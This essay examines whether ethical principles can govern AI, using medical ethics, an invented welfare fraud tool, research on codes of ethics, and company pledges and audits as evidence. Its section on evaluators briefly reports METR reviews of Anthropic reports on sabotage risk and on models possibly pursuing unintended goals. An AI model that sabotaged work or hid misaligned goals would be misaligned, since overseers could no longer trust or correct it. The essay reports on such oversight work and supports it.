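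Reviewers also noticed that the lists resembled the four principles of medical ethics, which looked promising because those principles have influenced how medical schools teach and how hospitals set policy. Mittelstadt argues that they succeeded in medicine because doctors have a common aim and a duty of loyalty to their patients, a long professional history, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and laws and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI development lacks all four of these conditions, so similar principles may be less successful there.

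### How principlism works

Principlism is the approach from medical ethics that reasons from a few general principles, specified and balanced case by case. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in 1979. Their four principles, as *PrinciplismQA* (2025) summarises them, are:

- *autonomy*, respecting patients' right to make informed decisions, including to refuse treatment;
- *non-maleficence*, avoiding unnecessary harm;
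- *beneficence*, acting in the patient's best interest;
- *justice*, distributing care fairly and treating patients equally.

*Health Care Ethics* traces the idea to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Ross called them *prima facie* duties, meaning each binds a person unless it conflicts with a weightier duty.

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes specification and balancing as the two ways to apply an abstract principle to a particular case. *Specifying* a principle means adding detail about what it requires, of whom and when. Respect for autonomy might become "a surgeon must obtain informed consent", and then "unless the patient is unconscious and waiting would endanger their life". *Balancing* means deciding which principle matters more when two conflict. If a patient tells a doctor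 that he plans to attack someone, autonomy is a reason to keep his secret and non-maleficence is a reason to warn the victim. The doctor has to consider how likely and how serious the attack is, and whether there is a way to prevent it that reveals less.

The benefits office would have to do the same. It could specify "be transparent" as a duty to tell each flagged claimant which three facts contributed most to the flag. That might help fraudsters avoid being flagged again, so the office would have to balance openness against protecting public money. It might decide to reveal the facts but not the thresholds.

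*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) argues that people follow rules but weigh principles against each other, so critics who complain that AI principles give no instructions are expecting principles to work as rules. Ratti compares principles to a constitution, which communities turn into detailed standards. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison and points out that nobody criticises a constitution for failing to regulate medical appliances.

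Mittelstadt agrees that principles need this further work but doubts that AI developers are well placed to do it. The comparison with constitutions seems to support him, because a country with a constitution normally also has a legislature to write detailed laws and courts to apply them.

### Whose interests come first

Doctors disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but they share the aim of helping the patient. A doctor is also a *fiduciary*, someone with expertise or power who must act loyally for a person who depends on them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that this loyalty means fiduciaries must not benefit themselves at that person's expense without consent.

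Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their managers press them to cut costs and raise profits, and their companies' main fiduciary duties are to shareholders. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also reports that developers in surveys describe pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of practical work on ethics. People who want different things then compete over how to interpret a principle. The fraud tool's supplier wants to renew its contract, the council wants to save money, and an honest claimant wants her rent paid on time, so all three can endorse fairness while wanting it to mean different things.

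But hospitals have to balance their budgets, and drug companies develop treatments for profit. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to those aims. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the first difference between medicine and AI depend heavily on the fourth, because enforceable law protects patients from a profit-seeking drug company more than a shared purpose does.

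A newer objection is that AI developers already have duties of loyalty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that their relationship with users meets a legal test for fiduciary status, because users rely on developers, who have wide discretion over things that affect users' interests. The test depends on the facts of a relationship, not on whether someone belongs to a recognised profession. If courts accepted this argument, it would considerably weaken Mittelstadt's first point for products such as chatbots.

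It would do less for the claimant, because the fraud tool's user is the council. She didn't choose the tool and may not know it exists, so a supplier could be fully loyal to its user and still treat her badly. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, Véliz favours fiduciary duties for anyone who handles personal data, which would come closer to protecting her. But Véliz adds that people's data should never be used against them, which, taken literally, would rule out fraud detection.

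Mittelstadt also acknowledges that public bodies may have a built-in commitment to the public interest, so this part of his argument applies more strongly to the private supplier than to the council.

### Norms that grew out of scandals

Medicine has had centuries to work out what makes a good doctor, and it has revised its standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated for decades without telling them. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, required patients to obey their physicians promptly, but the current one allows them to refuse any treatment.

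AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable history. The codes of their main professional associations are short and theoretical. Developers may also never see the harm they do. A surgeon usually finds out if a patient bleeds, but the engineer who set the fraud tool's threshold may never hear of the claimant who fell behind on her rent. Because large teams build these systems, a fault can be hard to trace to anyone's decision.

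So developers have to decide largely for themselves what words like "fairness" and "dignity" require. Mittelstadt calls these *essentially contested concepts*, a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. People can reasonably disagree about what such a concept means because the answer depends on their wider moral and political beliefs. Two people may both sign a statement that AI must be fair and then disagree about nearly every case. Mittelstadt warns against mistaking that kind of compromise for agreement.

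Medical ethics is younger than this history suggests. Véliz points out that it did not fully develop until the 1970s, and that hospitals had virtually no ethics committees before then. If medicine built much of its system in a few decades, AI might do so too. The philosopher Björn Lundgren similarly describes ethical guidelines for AI as in their "methodological adolescence". Mittelstadt accepts that AI developers could adopt stronger standards, but expects this to be difficult because medicine has fairly narrow aims, while AI can be used in almost any kind of work. That is a good reason to doubt that one profession will ever cover all of AI, but people who build a single kind of tool, such as fraud detection for councils, may find it easier to agree on standards.

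Another objection is that new technology often enters settings that already have norms. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) criticises AI principlism for encouraging the idea that AI is new moral ground and needs its own principles. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, is sceptical about the whole field and remarks that nobody has developed an ethics of printing or hammers. Public offices had procedures for giving reasons and hearing appeals long before they had fraud-detection tools. Those norms are much more specific than a principle such as "be fair", and they still apply when software makes the first decision.

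But someone has to build these norms into the software. The supplier's engineers may never have worked in welfare, and the clerks who know the norms may have stopped asking about the tool. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) notes that lay users and AI agents increasingly do professional work, such as giving legal and medical advice. This work then happens without the professional who would normally know its norms.

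### From "be fair" to a number

Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, professional boards and precedents. Clinicians mostly follow hospital policies that already take the four principles into account, and seldom reason directly from the principles themselves. Software designers have methods too, such as *value-sensitive design*, which brings the people a product will affect into the design process, along with their values. But researchers have tried these methods mainly in universities, Mittelstadt says, and companies have reason to skip them because they take time and money. The methods also cannot ensure that the finished product reflects the values people discussed.

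Mittelstadt describes putting principles into practice as a series of steps from principles to norms and then to technical requirements. Each step involves a moral choice that needs its own justification, so even if everyone accepts a principle such as "the fraud tool must be fair", that does not justify the technical requirement derived from it.

Suppose the office has 1,000 claimants with regular wages, of whom 50 are committing fraud, and 1,000 with irregular wages, of whom 200 are. The tool catches 80% of the fraud in each group and flags 10% of the honest claimants in each, so the two *false-flag rates* are equal. But it flags 135 people with regular wages and 240 with irregular wages. Someone who thinks fairness means flagging both groups equally often could ask the office to cancel 105 of those 240 flags at random. If the cancelled flags have the same proportion of fraudulent and honest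 claimants as the original 240, the results are as follows.

| | Regular wages | Irregular wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants committing fraud | 50 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| **Equal false-flag rates** | | |
| All flags | 135 (13.5%) | 240 (24%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| **Equal flag rates** | | |
| All flags | 135 (13.5%) | 135 (13.5%) |
| Honest claimants flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 45 of 800 (5.6%) |

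An honest person with regular wages is now nearly twice as likely to be flagged as an honest person with irregular wages. A better tool would not remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group committing fraud, *c* the share of fraud the tool catches and *f* the false-flag rate, then the group's flag rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *c* and *f* are the same for both groups, their flag rates differ by (*c* − *f*) times the difference in *p*, which here is 0.7 × 0.15, or 10.5 percentage points. That gap disappears only if both groups commit fraud equally often, or if *c* equals *f*, which would mean the tool flags honest people as often as fraudulent ones. The office could also equalise both the flag rates and the false-flag rates by catching less fraud in one group, but here it would have to catch only 27.5% of the fraud among people with irregular wages, compared with 80% among the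 others.

There are respectable arguments for both versions. An honest claimant can object if she is more likely to lose her rent money because other people with her kind of job cheat, which favours equal false-flag rates. But if the office has investigated people with irregular wages more closely for years, it will have found more of their fraud, so the figure of 200 may partly reflect where it looked. That is a reason to distrust the difference between the groups and to prefer equal flag rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that everyone accepts Aristotle's formula "treat like cases alike", but the formula leaves open which likenesses matter. It therefore doesn't settle whether the tool should treat honest individuals alike or groups alike.

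A third measure, the share of flags that are correct, gives another result. With equal false-flag rates, 67% of flags on people with irregular wages are correct (160 of 240), compared with 30% for people with regular wages (40 of 135). A real dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS disagreed about whether it discriminated against Black defendants, partly because they measured fairness differently.

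The principle "be fair" still rules out some tools, but it isn't enough to choose between the two versions in the table. For example, it rules out a tool that caught 80% of the fraud in both groups but flagged 20% of honest people with irregular wages and 10% of other honest people, because that tool would be worse than the first version by both of the original measures.

### Ways of making the choice

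One response is to replace the principle with a theory that gives an answer. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) criticises AI ethics for relying on several unranked principles and neglecting traditions such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefits and harms. In the example, equalising the flag rates spares 35 honest claimants and misses 70 fraudulent ones. If only total harm counts, the change is worthwhile when a wrong flag does more than twice as much harm as a missed fraud. This rule is definite, but people would then argue about the size of the harms, and anyone who cares about equality between groups would object that the total leaves it out.

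Other writers want a fair way to choose. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, proposes learning from public health ethics and paying more attention to the values that govern how people reach decisions. The benefits office could publish the figures for both versions, hear from claimants in both groups, give reasons for its choice and allow appeals, so that people who lost the argument might still accept the decision.

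Lundgren thinks guidelines can require much of this. A guideline can require developers to choose a measure of fairness, test the tool against it and publish what they did, without specifying which measure to use. On this view the vagueness of "fairness" is useful, because no tool can satisfy every sensible measure and the best choice may vary between settings. This seems right, and it answers the charge that vague principles are meaningless. Lundgren adds that publishing the choice lets people decide whether to use the product, but concedes that this works less well where products are similar. It doesn't work at all for people who can claim housing support from only one office.

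Developers can also use practical tools, such as software that tests for bias. In 2019, Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 sources to find tools and methods for applying ethical principles. The tools they found were concentrated on explaining an algorithm's decisions after the fact, perhaps because that looks like a problem mathematics can solve, and most were hard to use. In their 2021 paper, Morley and colleagues concluded that nearly all such tools are either too flexible or too strict. If a tool calculates every fairness measure, for example, the supplier can report the most flattering one. A tool that requires equal flag rates is too strict because it imposes one side of a moral dispute on everyone.

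Even sorting requirements by principle can be difficult. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of the instructions developers write for coding agents, used Australia's official AI ethics principles and found the boundaries between fairness, accountability and human-centred values unclear. The researchers had to assign each instruction to the most specific principle that fitted. This rule is sensible for counting instructions, but it wouldn't help a developer whose instructions conflict.

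### Who can lose a licence

A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. Most software developers need no licence, so a professional association can expel them without ending their careers. Mittelstadt concludes that developers lose nothing by signing a code and may immediately gain in reputation. He cites research from other fields suggesting that codes change behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

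Véliz disputes the idea that ethics is ineffective without law. The Declaration of Helsinki, which sets standards for medical research, has shaped policy around the world without being legally binding. A profession can also suspend or expel members who break its code. But expulsion frightens doctors mainly because the law stops unlicensed people from practising medicine. Véliz reaches a similar conclusion and argues that computer scientists and engineers should need licences too.

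Véliz wants every technology company to have an ethics committee, with secure jobs for its members and the power to block grossly unethical projects. In less clear cases, the committee would only advise. A doctor may ignore a hospital ethics committee's advice but is likely to face more serious consequences if things go wrong, and the same could be true of a product manager. The risk of those consequences would help only if someone outside the company could find out what the committee had advised.

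Lundgren argues that the guidelines are not at fault for lacking penalties, because laws and product standards can supply them. Mittelstadt could agree, since this is why his title includes the word "alone". Some principles have become law since 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several, including the European Union's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

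### What Mittelstadt claims and recommends

Mittelstadt thinks principles can still focus public debate and make developers more aware of ethical problems. He also does not treat medicine as a complete success. Its standards have not prevented all negligence, and philosophers have criticised principlism there too. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in 1990 that its principles are at best a checklist of things to remember.

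The claim in the title is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anything could guarantee ethical AI, including law. The comparison with medicine is more informative, but it relies on differences between the two fields. Mittelstadt did not test whether companies that adopt principles behave better than those that don't.

Ratti's more basic objection is that AI principlism need not depend on the comparison with medicine. Beauchamp and Childress based their principles on a *common morality* that applies to everyone. If building AI is just another human activity, developers have the same reason as anyone else to avoid harming people. This is a good answer to the claim that the principles apply only to doctors, but it doesn't resolve Mittelstadt's main worry, that developers may not act on principles that apply to them.

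He ends with five recommendations:

1. *Define how principles will have an effect.* Organisations need binding and visible accountability, with documentation, ethical review and independent audits.
2. *Work from the bottom up.* Researchers should study real commercial systems, which companies would have to open to them, and build guidance from particular cases.
3. *License developers of high-risk AI.* Licensing could start with systems that carry unusual risks or are built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police.
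4. *Examine organisations as well as individuals.* A code for engineers leaves the employer's business model unquestioned.
5. *Treat ethics as a continuing process.* Technical fixes will not settle old moral disagreements, and people should expect those disagreements to continue.

The fraud tool would come under the third recommendation because its supplier built it for the public sector. Mittelstadt also lists eight questions to ask about any statement of principles, including how anyone will know whether people follow it and what happens if they don't. A code that said only that the council "uses AI fairly and transparently" would answer neither question.

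### Useless, or useful in another way

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because companies can define the key terms to suit their plans, isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. To illustrate toothlessness, Munn describes an advisory council that Google announced in 2019, which was to review the company's AI projects against its principles but could not veto any of them.

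Munn also thinks principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. He favours broader work on social injustice and narrower work on accuracy and auditing. But he assumes the resources are fixed and would otherwise go to better projects, and gives little evidence for this. The alternatives also rely on principles more than he suggests. An auditor who checks whether the fraud tool is fair must first decide which of the two rates to compare. Lundgren accuses Munn of choosing weak guidelines as examples, and points out that many others already call for audits and for consulting the people affected.

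In her 2022 defence of principlism, Elizabeth Seger argues that principles can shape a profession's culture as well as provide a starting point for rules. "Do no harm" gives a doctor very little guidance in any particular case, but repeating it to students influences what they notice and what their colleagues will tolerate. The principle of respect for autonomy likewise helped displace the older attitude that the doctor knows best. Seger also argues that such norms guide people where no rule applies, and that people follow rules more willingly when they share the values behind them. She therefore wants both principles and enforceable rules.

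This is compatible with Mittelstadt's conclusion, and it explains how a vague principle could do some good. But it depends on professional ties that he says AI lacks. "Do no harm" spreads through medicine because doctors train together, work under senior colleagues and care about their standing in the profession. Posting a principle on a company's website doesn't shape its engineers' habits in the same way. Medicine's change of attitude also followed scandals and new laws, so it is hard to say how much of it the principles caused.

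Seger's argument suggests that normalisation could help scrutiny. If new clerks learned to ask "What would this flag look like if it were wrong?" as routinely as they check a postcode, clerks might still be asking it long after anyone felt uneasy about the tool.

### When the public stops watching

One of Mittelstadt's remarks bears directly on normalisation, although he does not discuss the topic. He writes that risks to their reputation may push companies to take ethics seriously, but that these risks matter "only as long as they remain in the public consciousness".

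His paper does not make this argument, but if stated principles work mainly through reputation, they will tend to weaken as a tool becomes normal, just when its users may also be checking it less. Suppose the fraud tool produces 100 wrong flags a month. In the first year, the clerks catch 60, and pressure from the local newspaper leads the council to correct half of the other 40, so 20 remain. By year three, the clerks catch only 20 and the newspaper has lost interest, so outside pressure corrects a tenth of the other 80, and 72 remain. If an independent audit instead corrected half of whatever the clerks missed, regardless of how anyone felt about the tool, 40 would remain in year three.

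These numbers are invented. Public attention does not always fade, and in American surveys, concern about AI has stayed high as use has grown. But someone who worries about AI and jobs may not be watching a council's fraud tool. Attention can also achieve little while it lasts, as Clearview's growth after the outcry of 2020 suggests.

Principles might even speed up the loss of scrutiny. Mittelstadt warns that principles without penalties may give false assurance that AI is trustworthy. Morley and colleagues (2021) fear that ethics tools can create a "false sense of security" and so lead to complacency, especially when developers treat them as a one-time test. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) notes similar warnings that publishing an ethics statement can replace accountability. Munn describes principles as failing silently while business carries on as usual.

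These warnings are not findings, but researchers could test them by giving two groups of trainee clerks the same tool and error figures, and telling only one group that the tool meets the council's ethical principles. If that group opened fewer files, the statement would have reduced scrutiny without improving the tool.

Published principles could also make a settled practice easier to challenge. A welfare adviser who joins the office's list of contacts in year five has not spent years getting used to the flags. If the council has promised in writing that claimants can learn why it stopped their money, she can quote the promise and ask for the reason, but this helps her client only if the council has to answer.

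## Evidence on codes, pledges and enforced rules

Mittelstadt argued that principles do little unless someone enforces them, but he didn't test this. Other researchers have tested codes of ethics, mostly by asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations. There is also a growing record of what AI companies promised and what they did next.

### Showing developers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, then read 11 short scenarios, many of which came from questions developers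 had posted online. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

About half the participants read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an official test. Among professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code said they would write such software, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

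The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a single vignette only if the code changed the answers of roughly 27 people in 100. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what a code adds to that message. Participants also only said what they would do, with no deadline or manager to worry about.

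More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but this side result suggests that a story about real consequences could influence people more than a list of principles. New clerks in the benefits office might learn more from the file of a family who lost their home because they were wrongly flagged than from the council's AI code.

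### Having a code and enforcing it

Experiments in other fields have given mixed results, and McNamara and colleagues cite several in which a code reduced unethical choices. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work, separating the effect of having a code from that of enforcing it. Having a code made no detectable difference once they allowed for the rest of an organisation's ethical culture, but people behaved less unethically where organisations enforced their codes.

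This supports Mittelstadt, though not conclusively. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the finding about enforcement rests on few studies. It also argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, enforcement may have the least effect on the people most likely to break the rules.

Codes seem to reach people who build AI. Aastha Pant and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners for a 2024 paper and found that most were reasonably familiar with AI ethics, mainly because of rules and policies at work. But people who know the principles may still lack the power to act on them. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues reported on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganisations broke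 up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could also put their careers at risk. Neither study measured whether products improved, so they help explain why a code might fail but don't show how often that happens.

### Scoring the White House pledges

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting what models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

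The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only two met the one on empowering trust and safety teams.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company could lose points if it took a measure without disclosing it. A company may have good reason, for example, not to describe how it guards its model weights. The scoring also favoured the half of companies that made no audio or image models, which automatically received full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures. Leaving out those points would lower the overall score to about 50%.

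Two researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on nearly a quarter of the 480 decisions, largely because the commitments were vague, the same problem that worried Mittelstadt. One commitment was simply to "advance privacy".

The scores also don't show that the pledges changed what companies did. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced AI, and may have been testing their models anyway. Checking this would require scores for the same companies from before they signed. Scoring them again every year would show whether they did less as public attention faded.

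### Promises that companies withdrew

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, Google published AI principles with a list of uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security.

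Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and some employees objected to the change. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of it. But Google kept the new version, whereas in 2018 it had let the drone contract lapse. Staff may have become more used to military work, but they may also have had less bargaining power after several rounds of layoffs. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also given some people a new reason to support military AI.

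Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company since 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The new version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. If one careful company stops and the others don't, the less careful ones will build the most powerful systems.

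That is a serious argument, but competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the commitment. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to be released from it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints, including one about this change, by Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had needed flexibility. He also listed things it had done for safety to its own considerable disadvantage, such as supporting state regulation when that was politically risky.

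Nine months later, in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the dropped commitment among its reasons. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Many signers follow AI closely, so the count is weak evidence of whether the wider public noticed.

Both companies cited competitors to explain their decisions. Americans' concern about AI stayed high throughout this period, so general worry about AI evidently isn't enough to make a company keep a particular promise.

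### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check a company's reasoning about its own safety only if the company shows them the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has gradually gained more access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the nonprofit's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

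Later reviews seem to have influenced what Anthropic told the public. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the second (METR, 2026). METR expected further changes in May, after reviewing a report on the risks of automating AI research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could still have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it at that stage, though it did neither. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet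 capable enough. They did not think the report came close to ruling out such goals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement in October. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

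METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

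METR used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

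Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. A month later, Anthropic announced the new terms, which answer only part of this criticism. A reviewer who sometimes contradicts the company is more credible than one who always agrees. But METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators if it dislikes what they write. METR has the duty and much of the information that oversight requires, but almost none of the power.

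Embedded evaluators might also get used to what they see. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and those supervisors have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors had become too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him this could happen within weeks. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having a second team repeat some of their work without seeing their conclusions.

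OpenAI had supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and in November 2026 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Four groups are less likely than one to miss a problem, but if OpenAI limits what each may examine, a problem could still fall outside all four agreements.

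### Promises with legal force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some promises enforceable. Large developers of advanced AI must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still withdraw a promise by changing its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes the change harder to keep secret.

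Companies can respond by promising less. Calvin also complains that Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he describes as weaker than its main policy and lacking binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei also defended this as necessary for flexibility. If only one of two documents can lead to a fine, a company has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the other.

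Older laws against misleading customers can have a similar effect. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. A court may reject the allegations, but the suits show how a company can have to defend its public assurances with evidence.

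The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

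The EU AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits as high-risk, so it would probably cover the fraud tool if the office were in the EU. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for this kind of system from August 2026 to December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for tools already in use. A tool could therefore have years to become routine before anyone had a legal duty to oversee it properly.

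A separate article, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. Its original wording requires companies and public bodies that develop or use AI to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff know enough about it. In its proposal for the amendments, the European Commission proposed removing this duty and having governments encourage literacy instead. Literacy has limits in any case, as the trial in Pakistan with doctors trained in AI showed.

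### When a required check becomes a formality

Laws that require human review assume that people can do it. In a 2022 paper, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the role these policies give them. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty tool look acceptable. He proposed instead that agencies, before adopting a tool, show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

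A real system in Poland closely resembled the invented benefits office. From 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which affected the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group. The low rate could mean that the software was usually right, but if it put even 5% of people in the wrong category, clerks corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes (0.58 ÷ 5). Clerks reported having little time, and some feared trouble with their managers. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

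Audits can become a formality too, or not appear at all. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

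Audits work better when they measure a specific error and name the companies responsible. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions the following year, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Nobody had measured those two before, so they may also have improved. Still, all three named companies fixed much of the problem without a law requiring it.

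It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor who was paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. False reports that a factory met the pollution standard fell by 80%, and those factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than fairness, but this is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect both what they report and what the audited company does. A council that let the fraud tool's supplier pick its own auditor would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

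### Mittelstadt's four gaps since 2019

AI development still seems furthest from having a *shared aim and a duty of loyalty*, one of the four things that Mittelstadt said medicine had and it lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so it is much weaker than a doctor's duty to a patient. Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they withdrew their promises, and Mittelstadt had expected competitive pressure to outweigh such commitments.

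AI developers have slightly more *professional history* than in 2019. Publishing risk reports and inviting outside tests have become common among the largest companies. These practices are new, and the companies can drop them. Google dropped its weapons pledge after less than seven years, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after less than three. There is also little sign of a profession behind these practices. In 2018, only 39 of the 105 developers in McNamara's study knew that the ACM had a code, and nobody seems to have repeated the question.

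*Methods for turning principles into practice* have improved more. Auditors can now measure how error rates differ between groups, researchers can score companies against their pledges, and METR can test a company's argument about risk from inside the company. These methods are much more useful for finding out what a system or company does than for deciding what it should do. The benefits office, for example, would still have to choose between its two versions of fairness.

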